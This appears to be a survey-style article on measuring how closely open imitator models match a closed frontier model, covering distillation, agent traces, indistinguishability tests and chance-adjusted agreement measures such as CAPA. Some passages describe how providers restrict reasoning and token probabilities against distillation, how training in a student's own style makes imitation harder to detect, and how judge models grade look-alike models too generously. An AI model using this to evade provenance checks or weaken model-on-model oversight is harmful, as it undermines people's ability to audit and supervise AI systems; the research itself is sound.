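# Measuring how closely open imitators match a frontier model's behavior

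## Source models, imitators and agent traces

A language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access through an API, an interface that takes text from a customer's software and sends text back. Other developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and change these open models.

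Developers of open models often train them on text from a stronger closed model. This is called distillation, and some providers have publicly accused rivals of doing it without permission. The new model may come to resemble the one it learned from in which problems it gets right, how it phrases its answers and, when it has tools, the order in which it uses them.

The source model is the frontier model that other models are compared with, whether or not anyone copied it. An imitator is a model that was, or may have been, trained to reproduce the source model's behavior. Behavioral fidelity is how closely the two models' behavior matches on a stated set of tasks under stated conditions. When one model is known or hypothesized to have trained on the other's outputs, the two are usually called student and teacher.

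### From model to agent

A language model on its own answers one prompt and stops. It keeps no memory between calls, and it can write a request to use a tool but can't carry it out. An agent combines a model with a scaffold, which is software that gives the model standing instructions and a list of tools, runs the tool calls it writes, feeds the results back as new input and determines when the run ends.

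The terms "scaffolding" and "harness" have no settled definitions. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and formats, and "harness" for the loop that executes them. Many developers use "harness" for everything except the model. The distinction seldom matters when comparing agents, and "scaffold" can stand for both.

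The scaffold's effect on behavior does matter. In *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025) ran the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in two ways with the same weights: once with a prompt to reason step by step and answer, and once as an agent that could run code and look things up. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that each require joining two facts, its score rose from 36.8 to 56.4 as an agent. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, its score fell from 79.2 to 69.2. The step-by-step answers also tended to open with a sentence on what the problem required, while the agent's answers tended to start with what it would calculate.

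Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite similar findings in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* as their reason for studying the whole system rather than the model alone. Anyone who compares an imitator in one scaffold with a source model in another is partly comparing scaffolds.

### What a trace contains

A trace is the record of one agent run: the messages, the tool calls, their arguments and their results, in order. Some authors call it a trajectory or a rollout. Take an invented case. A customer writes to an airline's agent that she is ill, wants to cancel booking KX7P2M and would like her money back. The scaffold has supplied the airline's rules, one of which is to ask before cancelling anything, and six tools. The run might go like this:

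| Step | Tool call | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | get_booking | booking: KX7P2M | Lisbon to Oslo, 14 March, light fare, 240 euros |
| 2 | get_fare_rules | fare: light | No refund without insurance |
| 3 | get_insurance | booking: KX7P2M | Active, covers illness |
| 4 | cancel_booking | booking: KX7P2M; reason: illness | Cancelled |
| 5 | issue_refund | booking: KX7P2M; amount: 240; to: card | Accepted, reference R-881 |
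| 6 | send_email | template: refund; reference: R-881 | Sent |

The customer's request is a message, and so is the model's question between steps 3 and 4, when it explains that her insurance applies and asks whether to go ahead. In each tool call, the name specifies the action and the arguments give its details. The results are the feedback, and they come from the airline's computers, not the model. Many models also write out their reasoning before a call, such as a note after step 2 that the refund now depends on insurance.

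Another agent could check the insurance first, skip the fare rules and send no email, and the customer would still end up with a cancelled flight and 240 euros. Both runs would get the same outcome score, so only their traces would show the difference.

Luo and colleagues formally define a trace as an opening observation followed, at each step, by an action, the next observation and the change in the environment. They list the change separately because an action can alter things that do not appear in the result (step 4 puts a seat back on sale). They caution that a trace describes one episode and does not establish how the agent performs in general. Models generate text partly at random, so the same agent may take a different path if given the same request again.

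### How likely a text is under a model

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually at random in proportion to these probabilities. Researchers can use the probabilities to calculate how likely a given model was to write a given text.

Suppose the text so far is "Your booking is" and the continuation is "now fully cancelled", with each word a single token. A model assigns the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, each given the words before it. The probability of the whole continuation is their product, 0.09. For long texts this product becomes unmanageably small, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Here −0.69, −1.61 and −0.11 add up to −2.41, which is the log-likelihood of the continuation under the model. A log-likelihood of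 zero would mean certainty (OpenAI, *Using logprobs*, 2023), and the further it is below zero, the less likely the text.

If a second model gives the same words probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6, the product is 0.024 and the log-likelihood is −3.73, so the continuation is 3.75 times as likely under the first model. Three words are too few to tell the models apart, but small differences like this add up over thousands of tokens, and some tests for identifying a model's teacher depend on them. To compare texts of different lengths, researchers divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens. They often report the result as perplexity, the exponential of the negative average, which is 2.2 for the first model and 3.5 for the second. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model gave every word a probability of 1.

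Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model on any text, whether written by a person or another model, and read off the probability it assigns to each token.

### Two routes from one model to another

A developer needs a copy of a model's weights to derive a new model from it by fine-tuning, merging or quantization. Fine-tuning continues the training on new data. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, which makes the model smaller and cheaper to run and usually changes its behavior little.

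A developer can also train a model on another model's outputs. The student can differ from its teacher in size and design, and the two need not share any weights. This is the only way to imitate a closed model without stealing its weights.

A model often inherits its weights from one model and learns behavior from another. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on reasoning text from its R1 model. The resulting models' weights descend from Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama, but their reasoning habits come from R1. An investigator who compares weights could therefore trace such a model to a different source than one who compares behavior, and both could be right.

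### Kinds of distillation

Classic distillation trains a student model on the teacher's token probabilities. Suppose that at one position in a reply the teacher gives "refund" a probability of 0.7, "credit" 0.2 and "voucher" 0.1. Training moves the student's probabilities toward those three numbers, and does the same at every other position. It does this by reducing a divergence, a measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities. The student learns which word the teacher gives the highest probability and how high that probability is.

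A student trained only on the teacher's text sees that the teacher chose the word "refund", but not how likely the alternatives were. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the teacher's probabilities then become 1 for the word that appeared and 0 for all others, so the training becomes ordinary fine-tuning, which raises the log-likelihood of the teacher's text under the student. It takes many sampled replies to convey what a single set of probabilities would. Training on text alone is nevertheless the normal way to learn from a closed model, and *SODA* (2026) calls it the dominant approach.

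In a newer variant of distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher scores every token, so the student gets corrections to its own mistakes. Frontier developers now use this internally on a large scale. According to *Distillation in 2026 (so far)*, the teachers in these pipelines are usually specialist versions of the same base model and no larger than the student. So the word "distilled" in a technical report does not imply that anyone copied a competitor. The scoring requires the teacher's probabilities. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this requirement by training a second model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's and training the student against it, using only text.

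Agent traces also let the student copy when the teacher calls a tool and with which arguments. Kang and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter teacher attempt 1,000 HotPotQA questions and 2,000 mathematics problems, discarded the runs that ended in a wrong answer, and fine-tuned students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on the rest. They trained the students to predict the teacher's reasoning and actions but not the tool results, which the environment produces. Before this training, most of the students could not produce usable tool calls. Afterward, the smallest performed about as well as a model three times its size that had learned only from the teacher's written reasoning.

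A student model can learn its teacher's decisions without adopting its prose style. In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) fine-tuned a small web-browsing agent on a frontier teacher's successful runs, then ran it on its own and had the teacher rewrite each failed run from the first mistake onward. The student's perplexity on these corrections was several times its perplexity on its own steps. The increase was mostly in the reasoning, where perplexity could rise tenfold, and was much smaller in the actions. When the teacher instead wrote its corrections in the student's style, and the training objective also kept the student's reasoning close to its old habits, the students beat those from other training methods by about 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points on a benchmark of web tasks. This makes imitation harder to detect, because a student trained this way could act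 like its teacher while still writing in its own style.

An outsider with API access can train on a closed model's text and agent traces. Token probabilities are mostly unavailable, and the traces omit the model's reasoning.

### What an observer can see

An investigator comparing two models works under much the same limits as an imitator. If the source model is closed, the investigator can see the text of its replies and, if the investigator supplies the tools, every tool call with its arguments.

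OpenAI returns a summary of a model's reasoning on request, but never the original. It also removes stored reasoning from a conversation when a customer switches model family or organization, which it describes as one of its safeguards against distillation. Google also returns summaries. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, says that its newer models don't return even a summary by default, and that several of them may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the reply. According to the guide, a different model writes the summaries, so anyone who studies their wording for traits of the source model is also studying the summarizer.

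Token probabilities have become scarce at the frontier:

- OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to drop requests for them unless they turn reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra does not allow. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna do.
- Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface to Claude, its family of models, that ignores such requests and always leaves the field empty.
- On Google's developer forum a user, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked whether their absence was a bug. The reply was that Gemini's 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended.

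The restrictions also cover temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is. OpenAI has developers remove it whenever reasoning is on, and recent Claude models reject any value below the default in Anthropic's documented interface. An observer therefore cannot reduce the randomness and has to repeat each task enough times to average over it.

An observer can inspect nearly everything about an open imitator, including its full reasoning, the probability of every token, the activity inside the network and the weights. The observer can also freely change the scaffold. The download usually doesn't include the training data, and if developers published it, much of the investigation would be unnecessary.

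An investigator can compute the probability the imitator assigns to the source model's text, but usually not the probability the source model assigns to the imitator's text.

Comparing imitators with their source model serves three purposes. A provider that suspects a rival of training on its outputs needs evidence that coincidence could not explain equally well. Analysts want to forecast what an imitator can do on untested tasks from how closely it matches the source model on tested ones. To oversee replication, governments and safety researchers need to know how soon a frontier model's abilities appear in models that anyone can download and modify, and whether its safety behavior appears with them.

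## What it means for one agent to match another

Researchers who report that an imitator matches its source model may mean any of four things. From the least to the most demanding:

1. Equal average scores: the two agents solve the same share of a set of tasks.
2. The same outcome on each task: they succeed and fail on the same ones.
3. The same distribution of actions in each situation: after the same history, they choose each possible next step equally often.
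4. Indistinguishability to an observer: someone who sees their behavior can't tell which agent produced it.

### From average scores to actions

Suppose two agents attempt ten customer-service tasks. One solves only the first five and the other only the last five. Both score 50%, but their results differ on every task. Equal averages guarantee similar results only when the scores are near 0% or 100%. For example, two agents that each solve 95% of the same tasks must get the same result on at least 90% of them.

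Two agents can also get the same result on every task but work differently, as in the airline example. The differences can be larger when both fail, since one may refund the wrong amount while the other cancels the wrong flight. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), which compares repeated runs of clinical agents, concludes that a benchmark score can stay stable while an agent's actions change. Its evidence comes from agents that failed at least some of the time. No agent passed every run of a task and also changed what it ordered between runs.

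An imitator matches the source model's actions if it takes each action with the same probability as the source model. Suppose that when cancelling a booking, the source model asks for confirmation first in 70% of runs and cancels directly in 30%. Two runs of the source model then make the same choice 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). An imitator that always asks makes the same choice as the source model more often, 70% of the time, even though it has the wrong distribution and never cancels directly, which is the riskier action.

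The standard for an imitator is therefore the source model's consistency with itself, which is often low. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, ten times each on 19 tasks. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input. To score the similarity of two tool sequences, the paper divided the number of edits needed to turn one into the other by the length of the longer one, then subtracted the result from 1. An airline agent that left out two of the six calls would score 0.67 against the full run. Runs of the same model averaged 0.87 on this measure and 0.69 on a similar one for tool arguments, and their final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions. The models averaged between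 2.3 and 4.2 different action sequences per question.

### Indistinguishability to an observer

Two agents with the same distribution of actions may still differ in wording or speed. An observer who saw only their tool calls could not tell them apart, but one who read their messages might. The students that Ishmam and Marino trained to keep their own style are a step toward such a pair.

Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, defines indistinguishability through a game borrowed from cryptography:

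1. A challenger secretly picks the teacher or the student at random.
2. An observer, whom Hasan calls the adversary, sends up to q prompts and may choose each one in light of the earlier replies.
3. The chosen model answers all of them.
4. The observer guesses which model it was.

The observer's advantage is |Pr[correct guess] − 1/2|. It is 0 for an observer who is right half the time and 0.5 for one who is always right. An observer who is always wrong also has an advantage of 0.5, because reversing the guesses would make them all correct. The student is (ε, q, t, A)-indistinguishable from the teacher on a stated distribution of prompts if no observer in the class A has an advantage greater than ε when limited to q prompts and t units of computation.

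Changing any of these conditions can change whether two agents count as matching. For example, suppose the source model asks before cancelling 70% of the time and the imitator always asks. An observer who sees one such choice does best to guess "source model" after a direct cancellation and "imitator" otherwise. This guess is right 65% of the time, an advantage of 0.15. Over ten separate runs, the source model will almost certainly cancel directly at least once, and the observer will be right about 99% of the time. The advantage is zero if the prompts never involve a cancellation. It is also zero if the observer sees only whether the customer got her money back and customers always confirm.

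Researchers can't test every observer in a class, so they try several and report the advantage of the most successful one. This is a lower limit on the advantage of the whole class. A high figure shows that the two models differ, but if the figure is low, a better observer might still tell them apart.

Hasan tested small open models. The teachers were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which have about 3 billion parameters each, and the students were models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters from the same two families. Hasan generated 5,000 prompts from templates in ten categories, such as coding, summarization and safety-sensitive requests, then trained each student on its teacher's replies to 4,000 of them and kept the other 1,000 for testing. The training used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

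Hasan measured semantic similarity by converting each reply to a vector that represents its meaning and taking the cosine of the angle between the teacher's and student's vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Distillation raised the Qwen student's average from 0.788 to 0.862 and the Llama student's from 0.814 to 0.874. Because both students scored near 0.8 before they had trained on any of these replies, a score at that level is poor evidence of distillation, at least between models from the same developer.

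Two small classifiers, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, were trained to predict whether the teacher or the student wrote a reply, given the prompt and that reply. DistilBERT was right 77.8% of the time for the original Qwen student and 59.8% for the distilled one. For the distilled Llama student, DistilBERT was right 54.5% of the time and RoBERTa was at chance (49.9%).

Hasan also had a Llama model compare the Qwen teacher's and student's replies and pick the teacher's. Such judges can favor whichever reply comes first, so Hasan presented each pair in both orders and counted only the prompts on which the judge picked the same reply twice. On these prompts, distillation reduced the judge's accuracy from 65.8% to 58.1%, and its advantage over chance from 0.158 to 0.081. The judge was consistent on only 64% of prompts before distillation and 53% after, while random picks would be consistent on 50%. Counting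 the excluded prompts as 50% correct, its accuracy was about 60% before and 54% after. For the distilled student, the judge was most accurate on formatting, technical questions, coding, and prompts with typos or other noise.

These observers all judged one prompt at a time, the smallest possible query budget. If DistilBERT is equally accurate on replies from both Qwen models, a majority vote over 101 independently drawn prompts would raise its accuracy at recognizing the distilled student from 59.8% to about 98%.

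### What changes with whole traces

Hasan's test involved no tools. An observer who sees an agent's whole trace also learns the order in which it gathers information, how it reacts to an error, and when it decides it has finished. This is much more evidence, but the steps of a run depend on each other. One unusual choice at step 2 may account for everything after it, so a 50-step run provides far less evidence than 50 independent samples.

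In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a model can be identified from its browsing behavior. They had 14 models browse Wikipedia and Amazon through the same scaffold while a script on each page recorded clicks, scrolls, keypresses and their timing, but none of the models' text. A classifier then tried to identify the model from these records. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false identifications and would be about 0.07 by chance, was 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. Timing was the most informative feature. Adding random delays sharply lowered the score, but retraining the classifier on delayed traces largely restored it, partly because the classifier relied more on what the agents did. The study did not test teacher models against their students, which would presumably be harder to tell apart.

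### Why long runs are harder to match

Suppose an imitator takes the same action as its source model at 98% of steps. If the steps are independent, the imitator has a 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, chance of matching the source throughout a 50-step run. Matching throughout 90% of such runs would require 99.8% agreement per step.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same formula for the chance that a model completes a long task without error, but shows that the error rate does not stay constant. When models were given the simple task of keeping a running sum, their accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes. An imitator's departures from its source model may likewise make further departures more likely.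 In that case, if 98% is the rate of agreement before the first departure, about 36% of runs would still be identical, but the rest would drift further apart than they would if the steps were independent.

A departure can also take the imitator into unfamiliar territory. A student trained on its teacher's traces has seen only the situations that the teacher got into, and after a mistake it may have no example to follow. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage. Let ε be the probability that the student departs from the teacher's choice in situations the teacher reaches, T the number of steps, and J the expected total cost of a run, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

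J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε.

The square arises because a run of T steps has up to T chances to slip, and each slip can spoil up to T steps. With ε at 0.001, the extra cost is at most 2.5 for a 50-step run and 10 for a 100-step run. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that the cost does grow this fast on some problems. According to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), no training method can avoid quadratic growth without further assumptions about the problem, even if the student can consult the teacher during training.

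In many tasks, however, the runs rejoin. Ross and colleagues also proved that the extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is the student's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost when the teacher takes over afterward. If an agent mistypes a search, it only has to search again, so u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the run's length. If it cancels the wrong booking and can't restore it, u may be as large as the number of steps remaining. To keep errors low in the student's own situations, Ross and colleagues let the student act, recorded what the teacher would have done at each point, and added this to the training data. The corrections in Ishmam and Marino's study serve the same purpose.

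Yagubyan's results suggest that many differences are harmless. Variation in the arguments passed to tools did not predict failure, and much of it was trivial, such as "Alice" or "alice" in a search that ignores capitalization. But runs were correct 90% of the time when the choice and order of tools varied little, and only 61% when they varied a lot.

The measured agreement therefore depends on the method. One method is to replay the source model's traces and ask the imitator for the next action at each step. This estimates ε in the situations the source model encountered, but it doesn't test how the imitator handles the consequences of its own choices. Testing that requires running both agents freely from the same starting point.

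*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to score free runs. It starts from bisimulation, under which two situations are equivalent if they bring the same immediate reward and lead to situations that are themselves equivalent. The method compares two runs step by step and assigns 0 to equivalent actions, 1 to contradictory ones and 0.5 to unclear cases. It then adds up the scores, giving the first step full weight and multiplying the weight by a discount factor at each later step. With a factor of 0.9, two five-step runs that contradict each other only at step 3 score 0.81, while two that contradict each other from step 3 onward score 2.2. The paper uses the average score to measure one agent's consistency with itself. The same sum could compare an imitator with its source model, as long as the source model's distance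 from itself serves as the baseline.

### From likeness to copying

To conclude from similar behavior that a developer copied the source model, an investigator needs four premises:

1. The likeness is real and holds up over repeated runs and varied tasks.
2. It is greater than the likeness between the source model and control models, which are models believed to be unrelated to it.
3. Nothing other than copying explains the excess.
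4. The influence ran from the source model to the imitator. Release dates often settle this, since no one can train on outputs that do not exist yet.

Even then, the developer may have copied outputs or weights. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which identifies models from their behavior as coding agents, states that such behavioral evidence does not establish shared weights.

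How strongly a test of likeness supports copying depends as much on how often unrelated models pass it as on how often copies do. If 90% of real copies would pass, a pass multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.5 when 60% of unrelated models would also pass, but by 90 when 1% would. Four things other than copying can lead a model to pass.

Two agents may match because the task allows only one good path. Any competent airline agent, for example, looks up a booking before cancelling it. In Yagubyan's reruns, tool sequences were more alike on clearly specified tasks (0.89) than on ambiguous ones (0.79), and the gap for arguments was wider (0.72 against 0.52). Clear tasks probably make different models behave more alike too. Investigators can correct for this by separating the tools a task requires from the optional ones and, on benchmarks, by subtracting the agreement that two models with the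 same accuracy would show by chance.

Both models may have learned from the same public data. Yagubyan suggests that training collections for tool use contain many examples of the same kind of task, solved with the same sequence of tools but with different names and dates. That would explain why models are more consistent in which tools they choose than in the arguments they pass to them, though Yagubyan did not examine any training data. Two developers who used the same collection could then produce models with the same routines. Comparisons with control models trained on similar data, and with an earlier checkpoint of the suspected imitator, help to rule this out. If the likeness jumped between two versions, public data that both had trained on can't explain the jump.

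Two models may behave alike because both learned from a third. DeepSeek trained Qwen and Llama models on R1's reasoning, so two of these may resemble each other although neither learned from the other. A classifier that must choose from a list will name the nearest candidate even if the real teacher isn't on it. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried to detect such cases by leaving one model out of the training data and checking whether the classifier flagged its traces as unknown. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when the classifier had trained on it, with an F1 score of 0.96 on one of four sets of tasks. When it was left out, the classifier did worse than chance at flagging its traces on three of the four. A model with distinctive behavior can therefore still be mistaken for another, and the list of candidates should include any teacher the two models might have shared.

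The scaffold may determine how an agent behaves. Wang and colleagues describe a trace as a joint product of the model and its execution environment. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran six models in two browser scaffolds. Their classifier scored about 0.8 when trained and tested on the same scaffold, but between 0.10 and 0.21 when trained on one and tested on the other, where chance is 0.17. Changing the instructions also lowered accuracy. When the researchers gave four models a fixed procedure for shopping online, the F1 score of a classifier trained on the models' ordinary behavior fell from 0.917 to 0.443. A classifier retrained under the new instructions reached 0.955, so the models still differed, but in other ways. An investigator should therefore run the source model, the suspected imitator and the control models in the same scaffold with the same instructions, then repeat the comparison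 in a different scaffold. If the likeness disappears, the scaffold probably caused it.

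## Agreement on benchmark results

Developers usually publish benchmark scores when they release a model, so matching scores are often the first sign that an imitator has caught up with its source model. But two models with the same score can succeed on different tasks. Suppose each solves 80 of 100 tasks. If they fail the same 20, their results match on all 100. If they have no failures in common, their results match on only 60. If their failures are unrelated, both should succeed on about 64 tasks (0.8 × 0.8) and both should fail on about 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so their results match on about 68. Human ratings can mislead too, as they did in 2023, when raters found some imitation models about as good as ChatGPT.

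### Correcting for chance

Chance-adjusted agreement measures how far two models agree beyond what their scores alone would produce:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of tasks on which both models get the same result. Expected agreement is the share for independent models with the same scores, here 0.68. Cohen's kappa is observed agreement minus expected agreement, divided by 1 minus expected agreement. If the two models agree on 74% of tasks, kappa is 0.06/0.32, or 0.19. If they agree on 92%, it is 0.24/0.32, or 0.75. A kappa of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

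Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that if two models have the same accuracy, and the second copies the first one's result on a random share of tasks and succeeds or fails independently on the rest, the adjusted agreement equals the share copied. Copying on three quarters of the tasks would therefore give 0.75. Other causes can produce the same number, including tasks that are hard for every model.

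Adjusted agreement is harder to interpret when the models' accuracies differ. A model that solves 80% of tasks and one that solves 50% can agree on at most 70%, and they would agree on 50% if their results were independent, so their adjusted agreement can't exceed 0.4. If one model solves every task, adjusted agreement is 0 regardless of the other's results. The measure is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 tasks. It would be roughly twice as wide with 100, so the 0.19 above could easily be due to chance.

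*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compared people and AI agents on 500 questions about collections of documents. Their overall accuracy was similar, but their adjusted agreement was only 0.06 to 0.24. Agents of similar capability had an adjusted agreement of about 0.4 to 0.6 with each other.

### CAPA and the choice of wrong answer

Two models that give different wrong answers count as agreeing under this measure, because both are wrong. It also ignores how confident they were. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, addressed both problems with chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA, which applies to multiple-choice questions. The calculation has four steps:

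1. For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. This is the chance that they would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its probabilities.
2. Average these sums over all questions to get the observed agreement.
3. Calculate the expected agreement as p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × m. Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and m is the average of 1/(n − 1) over questions with n options. This assumes that independent models spread their wrong answers evenly.
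4. Put both numbers into the formula for chance-adjusted agreement.

Suppose that on a question with two options, one model gives them probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 and the other gives 0.51 and 0.49. Their top choices differ, although their probabilities are almost identical, and Step 1 gives an agreement of 0.50. If one model instead gives 0.99 and 0.01 and the other gives 0.51 and 0.49, they make the same top choice but differ greatly in confidence, and their agreement is 0.51. A model that is unsure of its answers therefore has a CAPA below 1 even with itself.

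If probabilities are unavailable, CAPA can assign 1 to the chosen option and 0 to the others. Comparisons with a closed-source model will usually need this version. Suppose the tasks in the earlier example, where two models agree on 92, are questions with four options. Both models are right on 76 and both are wrong on 16. The expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. If they choose the same wrong option on all 16, CAPA is 0.77. If they never choose the same wrong option, the observed agreement drops to 0.76 and CAPA to 0.31. The measure based only on right and wrong gives 0.75 in both cases.

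### Stronger models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from a public leaderboard, using MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects, and Big Bench Hard, which tests reasoning. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers, to keep distillation and continued training from distorting the result. Models from different developers may still have learned from the same teacher model, however. CAPA rose with accuracy, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Question difficulty explained little of the increase.

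A few months later, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) published a larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, the average pair gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even after the study controlled for these factors. An investigator who compares a strong imitator with weaker control models may therefore mistake the effect of capability for copying.

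Some pairs still agreed unusually often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. For comparison, two Llama models known to be related reached 97%. Agreement this high needs an explanation, but the figure alone doesn't show whether the cause is shared weights, a shared teacher or something else.

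Models choose some wrong options more often than others, which CAPA's baseline ignores. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), Tieman and Markou had 38 models answer ten sets of benchmark questions five times each. Wrong answers from two different models coincided up to 3.2 times as often as CAPA's baseline predicts. Tieman and Markou therefore calculated the expected rate for each pair from the wrong answers that the other 36 models gave to the same questions. This made pairs look less alike but barely changed their ranking by similarity.

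The correction matters most when models get many questions wrong. If two unrelated models are each right 30% of the time on four-option questions, and their wrong answers coincide 60% of the time only because some options are tempting, their CAPA would be about 0.17. At 80% accuracy, the same effect would add only about 0.03. So a positive CAPA on a hard benchmark is weak evidence of a link unless it exceeds the CAPA of control pairs on the same questions.

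Models that make similar mistakes also grade each other too generously. Goel and colleagues had 9 models judge free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the relationship remained after controlling for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues attribute this to judges accepting wrong answers that they would have given themselves. A source model is therefore a poor judge of its imitators' accuracy, and the same bias affects any scheme in which one model checks another.

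### Shared errors without an answer key

All these measures of shared mistakes need to know which answers are correct. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a way to detect some of them without that knowledge. They define false agreement as the share of false claims that both models accept as true. If the models wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

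false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72", gives a lower bound on false agreement. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is. The consistency floor is the share of pairs on which this happens. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. False agreement is 10% and the floor is 6%. The floor misses the other 4 pairs because at least one model answered each of them consistently.

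The study tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets. On three of these datasets, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false. The guaranteed floor was only 2% to 11%. The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Using probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' text.

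Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula shows why the effect is small. If both models wrongly accept 20% of false claims, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting both error rates to 15% would lower it to 6.8%.

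The number of errors two models share depends heavily on how often each is wrong, so the correlation between their errors is better evidence of a link between them. Even the correlation is a weak signal for tracing a model's origin. Among models of similar size, correlations within and across families overlapped so much that the difference was no longer statistically clear.

### Applying the method to agents

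Agent benchmarks usually record only whether each run passed, so there are no wrong options to compare. Failure categories can be compared instead. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a benchmark of long programming tasks, used GPT-5 to read the last 20 turns of each failed run and assign the run one category, such as a wrong solution, a syntax error or a tool error. The strongest models mostly struggled to produce correct solutions to complex problems. Tool errors accounted for 42% of failures by the smaller open model Qwen3 32B.

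Using failure categories instead of wrong options, an investigator can measure how often two agents fail the same task in the same way. The expected agreement should be calculated from how often each category occurs, since some are much more common than others. The labels are also uncertain. In *BenchTrace* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled the same failures in six environments, and their adjusted agreement on the category ranged from 0.23 to 0.64. Human experts had to settle the conflicts. Inconsistent labels can make two agents seem less alike than they are.

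Task difficulty causes the opposite error. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) compared 19 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source Python software. All the agents failed the same 55 tasks and solved the same 29. The problem persists with stronger models. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests longer programming tasks, all the models failed the same 38 of the 69 tasks.

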